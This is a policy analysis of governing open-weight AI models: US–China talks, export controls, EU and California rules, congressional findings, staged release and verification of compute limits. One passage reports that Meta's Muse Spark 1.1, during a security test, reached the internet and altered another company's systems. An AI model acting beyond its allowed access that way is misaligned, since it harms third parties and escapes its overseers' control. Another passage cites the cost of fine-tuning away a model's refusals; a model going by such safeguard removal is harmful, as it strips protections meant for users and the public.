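Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a separate session. The Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention a separate session or any exchange of testing methods. Neither does the Chinese state news agency's account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

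The main result was a pledge about military AI, which the public knows about mostly from Bessent. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In the same interview, he described a narrower promise that neither side would launch a "major" military operation without human involvement. In Xiong's account, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military pledge. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

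The spread of open weights does little to weaken this kind of promise, because a government can keep humans in charge of its own army however many people have downloaded a model. But the pledge covers only two armies, and each side would struggle to check whether the other is keeping it, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after one second has technically been involved.

Trump and Xi still disagreed on broader rules. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

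### What each side wants

The United States leads in closed models and has access to the best chips, while China is seeking wide adoption of its cheaper open models (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would therefore hurt China more, while a limit on the most advanced training would hurt the United States more.

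Trump argues that regulation would let China overtake the United States, and he told the UN General Assembly in September that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Bessent has called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump's government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. American officials don't oppose open models as such, and Bessent said in September that the United States needed to develop more of them to compete with China.

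Open models help China win users abroad even though it has fewer advanced chips, and they support its claim to be sharing the technology. However, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its best models. Looser American chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in Washington, so China is suspicious of safety proposals that would keep those controls in place. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and continued chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

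The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. It exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not models that it classes as posing systemic risk. The EU gains if other countries adopt similar rules, because competitors of European companies would then face more of the same burdens. It also has an interest in open models, because Europe trains few leading models and the French company Mistral publishes model weights.

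Countries that train no leading models would lose the most from a ban on open weights. They would have to rent AI from foreign companies, and another government could cut off their access, as American export directives showed in June 2026. They are also exposed to the attacks that open models make easier, and many have less money for defence. They might accept limits on the most dangerous models in return for guaranteed access to safer ones, or for help protecting hospitals and power grids. No agreement so far guarantees them either the access or the help.

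These differences make a comprehensive treaty unlikely soon. Before the Washington summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that formal agreement might be nearly impossible. But Sacks said Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries, which they have now roughly done.

### Would it help if both countries published their best models?

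Hedlin, who wants more American open-weight models, argues that two countries could more easily accept equal rules if companies in both published the weights of their frontier models. For example, a rule might ban publishing any model able to build complete exploits without human help. At present that rule would mainly hold back Chinese companies such as Zhipu, because the leading American companies don't publish their best models. Beijing could reasonably see it as a trade restriction. If American companies published equally capable models, the rule would restrict companies in both countries, and each government would have a concession to offer.

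The argument identifies a real obstacle, and the two countries have moved a little closer to this position since Amazon released Ergo. But building up the bargaining position would be risky, because any American weights published in the meantime would stay public even if the negotiations failed, whereas a country can dismantle missiles it built as a bargaining chip. Hedlin's side could reply that the talks would be about future models, and that Chinese companies will publish strong ones anyway. That reply works only while American releases are no more dangerous than models already available.

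If both countries had companies that profited from publishing models, both governments would hear the same objections to strict limits and could also end up agreeing on weak rules. The Chengdu Statement may be an early example of such an agreement, since both governments could sign it without asking their companies to change anything. Hedlin's argument is therefore more convincing for a shared testing requirement, which would let most releases go ahead, than for a ban on publishing the strongest models.

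### What can an incident channel do about a published model?

A Chinese company could publish a model, someone in a third country could retrain it for hacking, and copies of it could attack hospitals in both the United States and China. Neither government would control the attacker or be able to recall the weights.

A working channel would still help. If Washington suspected Beijing of ordering the attack, Chinese officials could quickly share evidence that it hadn't. The two governments could compare traces of the attack and warn hospitals about the flaw it was using. If the altered model was too large to run on a laptop, they could also order data centres in their own countries to cut off anyone running it. But the channel would not reach the attacker, and it does not include the third country's government, which could make an arrest.

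The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a better precedent for the channel than the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which people often compare it. The hotline is useful because the leaders on each end command the weapons they are discussing. Governments adopted the convention in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union had announced nothing until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days after the accident. Nobody could retrieve the fallout, but an early warning would have given neighbouring countries more time to protect people.

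That convention sets out which accidents a country must report and what information it must give. The American and Chinese governments have not said publicly who will staff their channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has described the channel as a way for each side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Such a channel suits closed models, because the company running one can see how people use it and tell its government. When a model's weights are public, the victims of an attack will often know about it before the developer does. A channel for open-weight models therefore has to let either government report an incident, whichever country the model came from.

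Each government also has reasons to stay silent. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, so Beijing might prefer to say less. An American warning about a Chinese model could look like an attempt to damage a competitor. A government can also refuse a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to speak to his American counterpart.

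The channel could help most before a company publishes a model's weights. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 in the days before Moonshot planned to publish it. With a working channel, they could have sent worrying results to Beijing while Moonshot could still delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. The United States and China would have to agree that a bad test result is grounds for an alert, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Each would also have to be willing to restrain one of its own leading companies because of test results from its rival.

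## Can governments control the release and spread of model weights?

Governments have the most control over a model before its developer publishes the weights. Afterwards they can make it harder to find, run or use in business, but they can't recall it. The table lists the legal tools available at each stage, from the model's developer to its users.

| Tool | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Does it work after publication? |
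|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or licences before release | Developers under the country's law or selling there | Other foreign developers, and people who modify the model later | No, except for later models |
| Export controls | Holders of unpublished weights and companies running hosted models | Misuse at home | Hardly at all |
| Rules for hosting platforms | Sites such as Hugging Face | Private copies, file-sharing networks and foreign sites | Partly |
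| Rules for cloud providers | People who rent chips to run a model | People with their own hardware, and foreign data centres | Mostly for large models |
| Procurement rules | Government agencies and their contractors | Everyone else | Yes |
| Company blacklists | The listed company and its business partners | People who download its models | Barely |
| Liability | Developers and businesses with money to lose | Anonymous users and most criminals | Yes, but usually only after harm |

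### Tests and licences before release

A testing rule requires developers to have their models examined before release. A licensing rule goes further, because developers must wait for permission to release them.

The United States began reviewing the most capable models in 2026, but its programme apparently excludes open-weight ones. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of start-ups called the Little Tech Association. The programme is officially voluntary, though MacCarthy notes that companies refusing to take part may face export controls.

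One objection to exempting open-weight models from government review is that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it any safer. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained access to the internet because of a configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, the government would review Muse Spark 1.1 but not Muse Spark 1.2, even though Meta can't withdraw a model once its weights are published.

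Opponents reply that testing an open-weight model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports a congressional estimate that it cost about $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6%. MacCarthy answers that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a company running a closed model can ban the user or fix the weakness. A better answer is to test what the model can do once its safeguards are removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

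Requiring a licence to release weights in the United States would also raise a constitutional question, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that block publication in advance. In 1979 a judge temporarily forbade *The Progressive* to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after other people published similar material. Another developer could similarly undermine a government's refusal to license a model by publishing an equivalent one.

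### What Europe and California require

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to do four things for each new model:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to businesses that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
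- publish a summary of the training data

Developers of open-source models don't have to do the first two if they release the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free licence. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, although the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

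The Commission was due to start enforcing these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and tell a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A recall would have little effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute separates some models with similar abilities. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took more than six times that amount, while training Kimi K2.5, which scores about the same, took just over half the threshold. The presumption of systemic risk would therefore apply to GPT-5 but not to Kimi K2.5, though the Commission could still designate Kimi K2.5 individually.

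The Act also asks little of people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The $4,400 spent on removing the safeguards of Zhipu's model might buy 2,200 hours on one chip at $2 an hour. If the chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be

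2,200 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or about a thousandth of the amount that would trigger those duties. The guidelines make sense for the thousands of people who adapt models harmlessly, but they also leave out someone who turns a safe model into a dangerous one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes no exception for open weights. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's own later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can fine these larger companies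 up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 doesn't require a licence or make models pass a test. A company could lawfully publish the weights of a very capable model if its own plan allowed this and it described the risks honestly. The law's threshold for training compute is also high. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is about a seventeenth of the threshold, and even GPT-5 falls below it, so the law mainly covers newer and larger models from the richest companies.

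### Export controls and the order to Anthropic

American export law makes large exceptions for public information. The Commerce Department's rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses exclude "published" information, and the separate rules for weapons exclude information in the "public domain". A company's confidential test results generally wouldn't qualify for either exception, according to a Lawfare article on biological information.

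In January 2025, the Commerce Department under Joe Biden issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule didn't control open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An American company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them online. The department's rules treat information as published when anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the rule's exemptions made it largely symbolic. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

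Free speech is one reason for the exception. Another is that export controls withhold things foreigners couldn't easily get elsewhere, and foreigners can easily download a file from a public website.

The US government used export law against two closed models in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

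The legal basis was doubtful. When someone uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's servers, so it isn't obvious that anything has been exported. The department relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the department didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exception for widely disseminated software, though that argument would have been difficult because customers never received the software.

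The US government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. In early July, Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled every copy of the weights. It would have achieved little if the company had already published them. The order was also much too broad, since a rule about foreigners cut off every American customer. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the general problem that officials have to avoid both controlling too little and controlling too much.

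In September, Khawam argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Unpublished weights are one chokepoint, and the computing power a developer needs for its next model is another. In November, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule may affect what Moonshot can train next year, but not how people use Kimi K3.1 Pro now.

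A control on downloads would be much less effective. Just Security points out that developers would have to check each user's identity, which would end open access, and that the control would do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Would China restrict its own models?

China has considered similar limits. In the summer of 2026, its commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including some not yet released. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the limits might cover open models as well as closed ones, according to The Straits Times. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under China's national security law. They feared that the United States might use Mythos to attack Chinese software.

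A group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a more detailed scheme in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or kept for domestic use. The proposal was not a draft law, but an official journal of China's Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion.

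Beijing does not seem to have announced any restrictions between the meetings and early December. Zhipu took part in the meetings and then published GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Later that month, American investigators could still say only that Beijing had "reportedly considered" limits. Beijing may be restricting unreleased models without announcing it. If so, the restrictions haven't yet stopped Chinese companies from publishing the strongest open-weight models.

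These talks make a shared rule easier to imagine. China might accept a limit for its own reasons, such as keeping useful technology from the United States, even if it doesn't share American fears about misuse. But a rule designed for that purpose could allow Chinese companies and the Chinese army to use models that foreigners can't inspect.

### What governments can do after publication

Most people get models from hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, an American company that an American court could order to remove a file. But Alibaba runs a similar platform in China, ModelScope, and users can also pass files directly to one another. Removal works best against casual users and very large files, and would be much less effective against a small model that thousands of people have already saved.

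Governments could also intervene through cloud providers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. A provider that offers Kimi as a ready-made service knows which model its customers are using and can filter their requests, while one that only rents out chips may not know what is running on them. CNAS (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department write security-testing guidance for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers, and publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release. The assessment would come too late to stop people from downloading the weights, but it would help cloud companies decide whether to offer the model and what to watch for.

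Governments can also refuse to buy or use a model, but they may not know which models they are using. Reuters found in September that a US government website for searching proposed regulations used an Alibaba model, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. The Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose on their websites whether they use Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). This might embarrass a company like Airbnb into switching, but it wouldn't affect anyone who hides their use.

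Blacklists have done little to stop the spread of weights. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what other companies can supply to a listed organisation. Zhipu was on the list when it published GLM-5.3, but Americans could still download the model. In 2025 the department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes this as a way to block American access to their technology, but Zhipu's case suggests that listing them would not do so.

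American officials have also threatened penalties for distillation. Copying a closed model this way breaks the developer's terms of service, but the developer can't easily enforce them against a fake account run from another country. In July, Bessent said that the United States could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. In September, three American security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. Beijing warned that it would retaliate, and on 20 November AsiaOne reported that American officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

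A developer sanctioned for distillation could lose foreign customers and access to banks, which might deter it from copying the next model, but the weights it had already published would still be available. Sanctions for distillation also wouldn't cover ordinary sales of training data. American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling such data to Chinese laboratories, according to a news report cited by congressional investigators.

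Liability means making someone pay for the damage a model causes. It works fairly well when a business carelessly puts a modified model into a product, because the victim can identify and sue the business. Suing the original developer is harder if a stranger altered the model and deliberately used it to commit a crime, since a court may decide that only the criminal was responsible. The developer may also be abroad, with no assets the court can seize. Very strict liability could persuade a developer to publish nothing, including models that do far more good than harm, because it would risk paying for the crimes of everyone who downloads its weights while earning nothing from most of them.

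### The dispute over a ban

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, some American technology companies feared that Washington would ban open-weight models. Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He instead asked for mandatory safety testing of open and closed models before release, strong chip controls, and action against distillation. According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Anthropic didn't sign an industry letter in favour of open models because Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that such models make safeguards easier to develop.

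Mandatory testing amounts to a ban on some models if the law forbids developers to release those that fail. Open-weight models would probably fail more often, because their developers can't rely on monitoring or filters to reduce the risk. A company could therefore support equal tests for everyone and still expect them to hold back its open-weight competitors. The important disagreement is about how dangerous a model has to be before it fails.

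MacCarthy accepts this consequence. He thinks that banning open-weight models as a class would be a terrible idea, but that tests must be backed by a ban on models that fail them. He expects such a ban to deter most users, because hosting platforms and big cloud companies would have to obey it and ordinary businesses wouldn't want to get their software from places that sell stolen credit cards.

The usual objection to banning open model weights is that criminals would ignore the ban while honest companies and researchers lost access. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them. Guns are a poor comparison because police can seize them and nobody can copy them. His other example, child sexual abuse images, is closer because those files, like model weights, are easy to copy. Bans make the images harder to find but don't eliminate them.

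Whether stopping most people from using a model is good enough depends on the harm. Keeping nine out of ten would-be fraudsters from using it prevents a lot of fraud, but one person with a copy may be able to start a pandemic. A ban on publication is much more useful against the pandemic risk than a ban on possession, because it can take effect before any copies exist. Both bans also hinder defenders, who may need the same model to investigate an attack, as Hugging Face did.

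*Responsibility follows control* argues for rules that target whoever controls each decision, such as the company that puts a model into a product. Under this approach, governments could block a release only on extraordinary evidence, when rules about products and their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. This is a sensible default for most models. But the evidence about a new model is often incomplete before release, and publication can't be undone, so requiring extraordinary evidence could allow some very harmful mistakes.

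*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, which is a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. Like a testing rule, a ban is difficult to apply to modified versions, and these are harder to trace because some developers don't reveal which model they started with.

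The June order shows why sovereignty matters. It cut off companies outside the United States that relied on Fable overnight, while a company running its own copy of Qwen would have been unaffected. A ban on open weights would leave more companies dependent on models that a foreign government can cut off.

### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They looked closely at three companies:

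- Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day.
- Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it.
- DoorDash had authorised 25 families of Chinese models for more than trivial use.

The committees concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. They found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the main open-model platform over the previous year, and that the best American open-weight model ranked only tenth in an independent comparison. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, so that ranking is probably out of date. The committees also accused China of deliberately making other countries dependent on its technology,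 and compared this to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace.

The evidence that American companies use Chinese models is good, because much of it came from the companies themselves. The comparison with Huawei is weaker. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, so Alibaba can't switch it off, and Airbnb says it relies "overwhelmingly" on American models. Dependence could still grow if businesses came to need each new Chinese release, especially since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

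The committees give a more worrying example from South Korea, where someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The committees made twelve recommendations. They want an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where each model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, with limited waivers for government use, and would have the government evaluate Chinese models systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The two chairmen also asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing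 resources and to have government agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

Most of these measures would change which models American organisations use without reducing the number of powerful models available to attackers. The Korean attacker, for example, didn't need a government contract to use one. A bill of materials would still be useful, because if testers found a hidden flaw in a model, companies like DoorDash could quickly check which of their products used that model.

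Congress is moving in the same direction with the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Both the bill and the House report treat a model's nationality as a large part of the danger. That is reasonable when the concern is espionage or political bias, but an American model that can write exploits is just as useful to a criminal as a Chinese one.

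### Releasing models in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose basing how openly a model is released on an assessment of its risks. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if the evidence from those stages was reassuring. They compare restricted access to the way some institutions let approved researchers use medical databases, but accept that applying this to AI would need careful design. For instance, a model may become safe to publish once defences improve or similar models are already public, whereas a hospital's data remains sensitive.

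Staged release, in which a developer offers a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights, is attractive because it leaves the irreversible step until last. Moonshot already does this, but it releases the weights less than two weeks after the hosted service. A legal minimum of, say, three months would give testers more time and let defenders use the model first. It would also roughly double the current three-month lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

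The vetted stage is the hardest to secure. A developer that gives its weights to 200 laboratories has to trust all 200 not to leak them. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Researchers could instead work on the developer's servers, with permission to fine-tune the model and examine its internal workings but not to download it. This would be much safer, though the developer could then decide which research to allow.

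American companies have little reason to publish the weights of their capable models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the leading laboratories an exemption from competition law, which they want so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. A fixed schedule could put pressure on the evaluators to pass models, because a laboratory whose model fails must either miss its deadline or publish something weaker. The rules should therefore state in advance that a failed test excuses the delay.

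### What if only one country acts?

Some measures are worth adopting even if other countries don't adopt them. A government can protect its hospitals and power companies better if it tracks which models they use. Procurement rules and public test results also work without foreign cooperation.

A testing requirement can affect some foreign developers too. MacCarthy wants access to the American market to depend on passing American safety tests, and the EU already applies its own rules to foreign companies. Such a requirement would matter to Moonshot, which sells a hosted service and could lose customers. A developer that only gives weights away would have less reason to comply.

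The effect of a ban on publishing powerful models would depend on which country adopted it. According to Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and Ergo trails them by about six. If only the United States banned publication, Kimi would still be available and the lag would stay at about three months. If only China did, Ergo would be the best open-weight model and the lag would grow to about six months. The lag might then grow further, because many large American open models are adaptations of Chinese ones. Three extra months would help more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

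China has more to lose than the United States from a ban on open models, but it could also do more to make one work. An American ban would mainly push users of American open models towards Chinese ones. Just Security similarly argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when developers on every continent share and adapt models.

Despite these limits, a country needn't wait for others to act. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that the United States shouldn't regulate AI at home because China won't. An American testing rule would make American releases safer even if China did nothing, and it would give negotiators a working example to offer. MacCarthy argues that exempting open-weight models gives up this bargaining power. American officials would be in an awkward position if they asked Beijing to hold back a model like GLM-5.3 until it passed a test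 they don't require of Meta or Amazon.

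## Could an international limit on computing power be verified and enforced?

A limit on computing power would prevent developers from training a dangerous model, whereas a rule about publishing weights matters only once somebody has trained one. Governments could probably check that the largest data centres were complying with the limit. Hidden clusters of a few hundred chips would be much harder to find, and the limit would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

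### Why governments would control chips

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, which people can copy and send abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power useful to regulators. Large training runs are easy to detect, because they need buildings and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips. Regulators can also count the operations that chips perform, which gives a rough measure of the resulting model's capability.

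Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the specialised memory in AI chips comes mainly from two or three firms. With so few factories, inspectors could record new chips before any buyer received them. This will get harder as China develops its own supply chain. Ansari warns that developing and installing the best monitoring hardware may take about as long as this concentration lasts.

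The European Union and California already use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, but they rely on what developers report. Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. A treaty would need better evidence, because a government risks much less by lying to a rival than a company does by lying to its own government, which can prosecute it.

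### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. Their draft treaty would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, while letting people go on using existing models. The United States and China would lead it. These are its main limits:

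| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any permitted training run | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 Nvidia H100s or the equivalent | The owner must register it and keep it in a monitored facility |

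The limit on clusters supports the limit on training. An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40% of their rated speed. Together they would perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

and a forbidden run would take

10²⁴ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years.

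Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume the chips reach 50% of their rated speed and use less precise arithmetic, which doubles that speed. On either estimate, the largest cluster anyone could own without registering it would be too slow to be much use for breaking the rule.

Anyone evading the limit would therefore buy more chips. On the five-year estimate, 160 H100s costing about $5 million would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

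The threshold is low enough to tolerate some undetected cheating, because a run of just over 10²⁴ FLOP is small by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as much computation and GPT-5 about 66 times as much. Matching GPT-5's computation in six months would take more than 10,000 H100s, which the authorities would have a good chance of finding.

That safety margin would heavily restrict ordinary developers. At $2 an hour for a chip, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so the ban would cover universities and small companies as well as the frontier laboratories. Marin, the open project that uses donated computing power, would exceed the limit by a factor of 2.5. Covenant-72B, at about half the limit, would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Each of its participants would also have to register, because their eight B200 chips are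 more powerful than the 16 H100s at which registration is required.

Someone evading the limit could also hide thousands of small clusters and connect them over the internet, using the low-communication methods described earlier. The original draft already prohibited this, but if inspectors found one of the clusters, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change meant to close this loophole. Under the change, a cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

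Limiting memory matters because of older chips such as Nvidia's A100, which is about a third as fast as an H100 but can have just as much memory. An unregistered site could have held about 50 A100s under the old limit on speed, but can hold only 16 under the new limit on memory. According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. Tens of thousands of sites would be very difficult to keep secret, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI's estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the exact figures are uncertain.

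### How inspectors could check compliance

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, confirming that countries are telling the truth about how they use their known chips and making sure that nobody has a large hidden supply. It describes six largely independent ways to do this: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also discusses physical inspections and ways to track where chips are.

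| Method | What exists now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Manufacturers' sales records and cloud companies' billing records | A shared international register that starts at the factory |
| Physical inspection | Inspectors, cameras and seals, as at nuclear sites | Permission to enter data centres |
| Remote location checks | A method based on response times | Chips that protect their secret keys against a government |
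| Monitoring inside the chip | Counters and security features on chips like the H100 | Tamper-resistant versions, installed on most chips |
| Monitoring traffic between chips | Some relevant network technology | Devices that both sides trust, and a way to analyse what they record |
| Power and other sensors | Electricity meters | A reliable way to tell training from other work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents in other fields | International protection and asylum for informants |
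| National intelligence | Satellites, spies and intercepted communications | Reliable detection of small sites |

Remote location checks work because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server's message within 4 milliseconds, the message and reply together have travelled at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the main weakness is that a smuggler who extracts this key could have another computer answer from the approved location.

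A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting method in which a data centre records all the work its chips do. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work on computers both sides trust and check that the results match. They then add up the hours the recorded work took to see whether the chips had enough spare time for a forbidden run.

This accounting has to be very accurate at a large site. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Inspectors who accounted for 90% of that work would still miss enough computation for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A higher threshold would make large data centres easier to check, but it would let developers train more powerful models.

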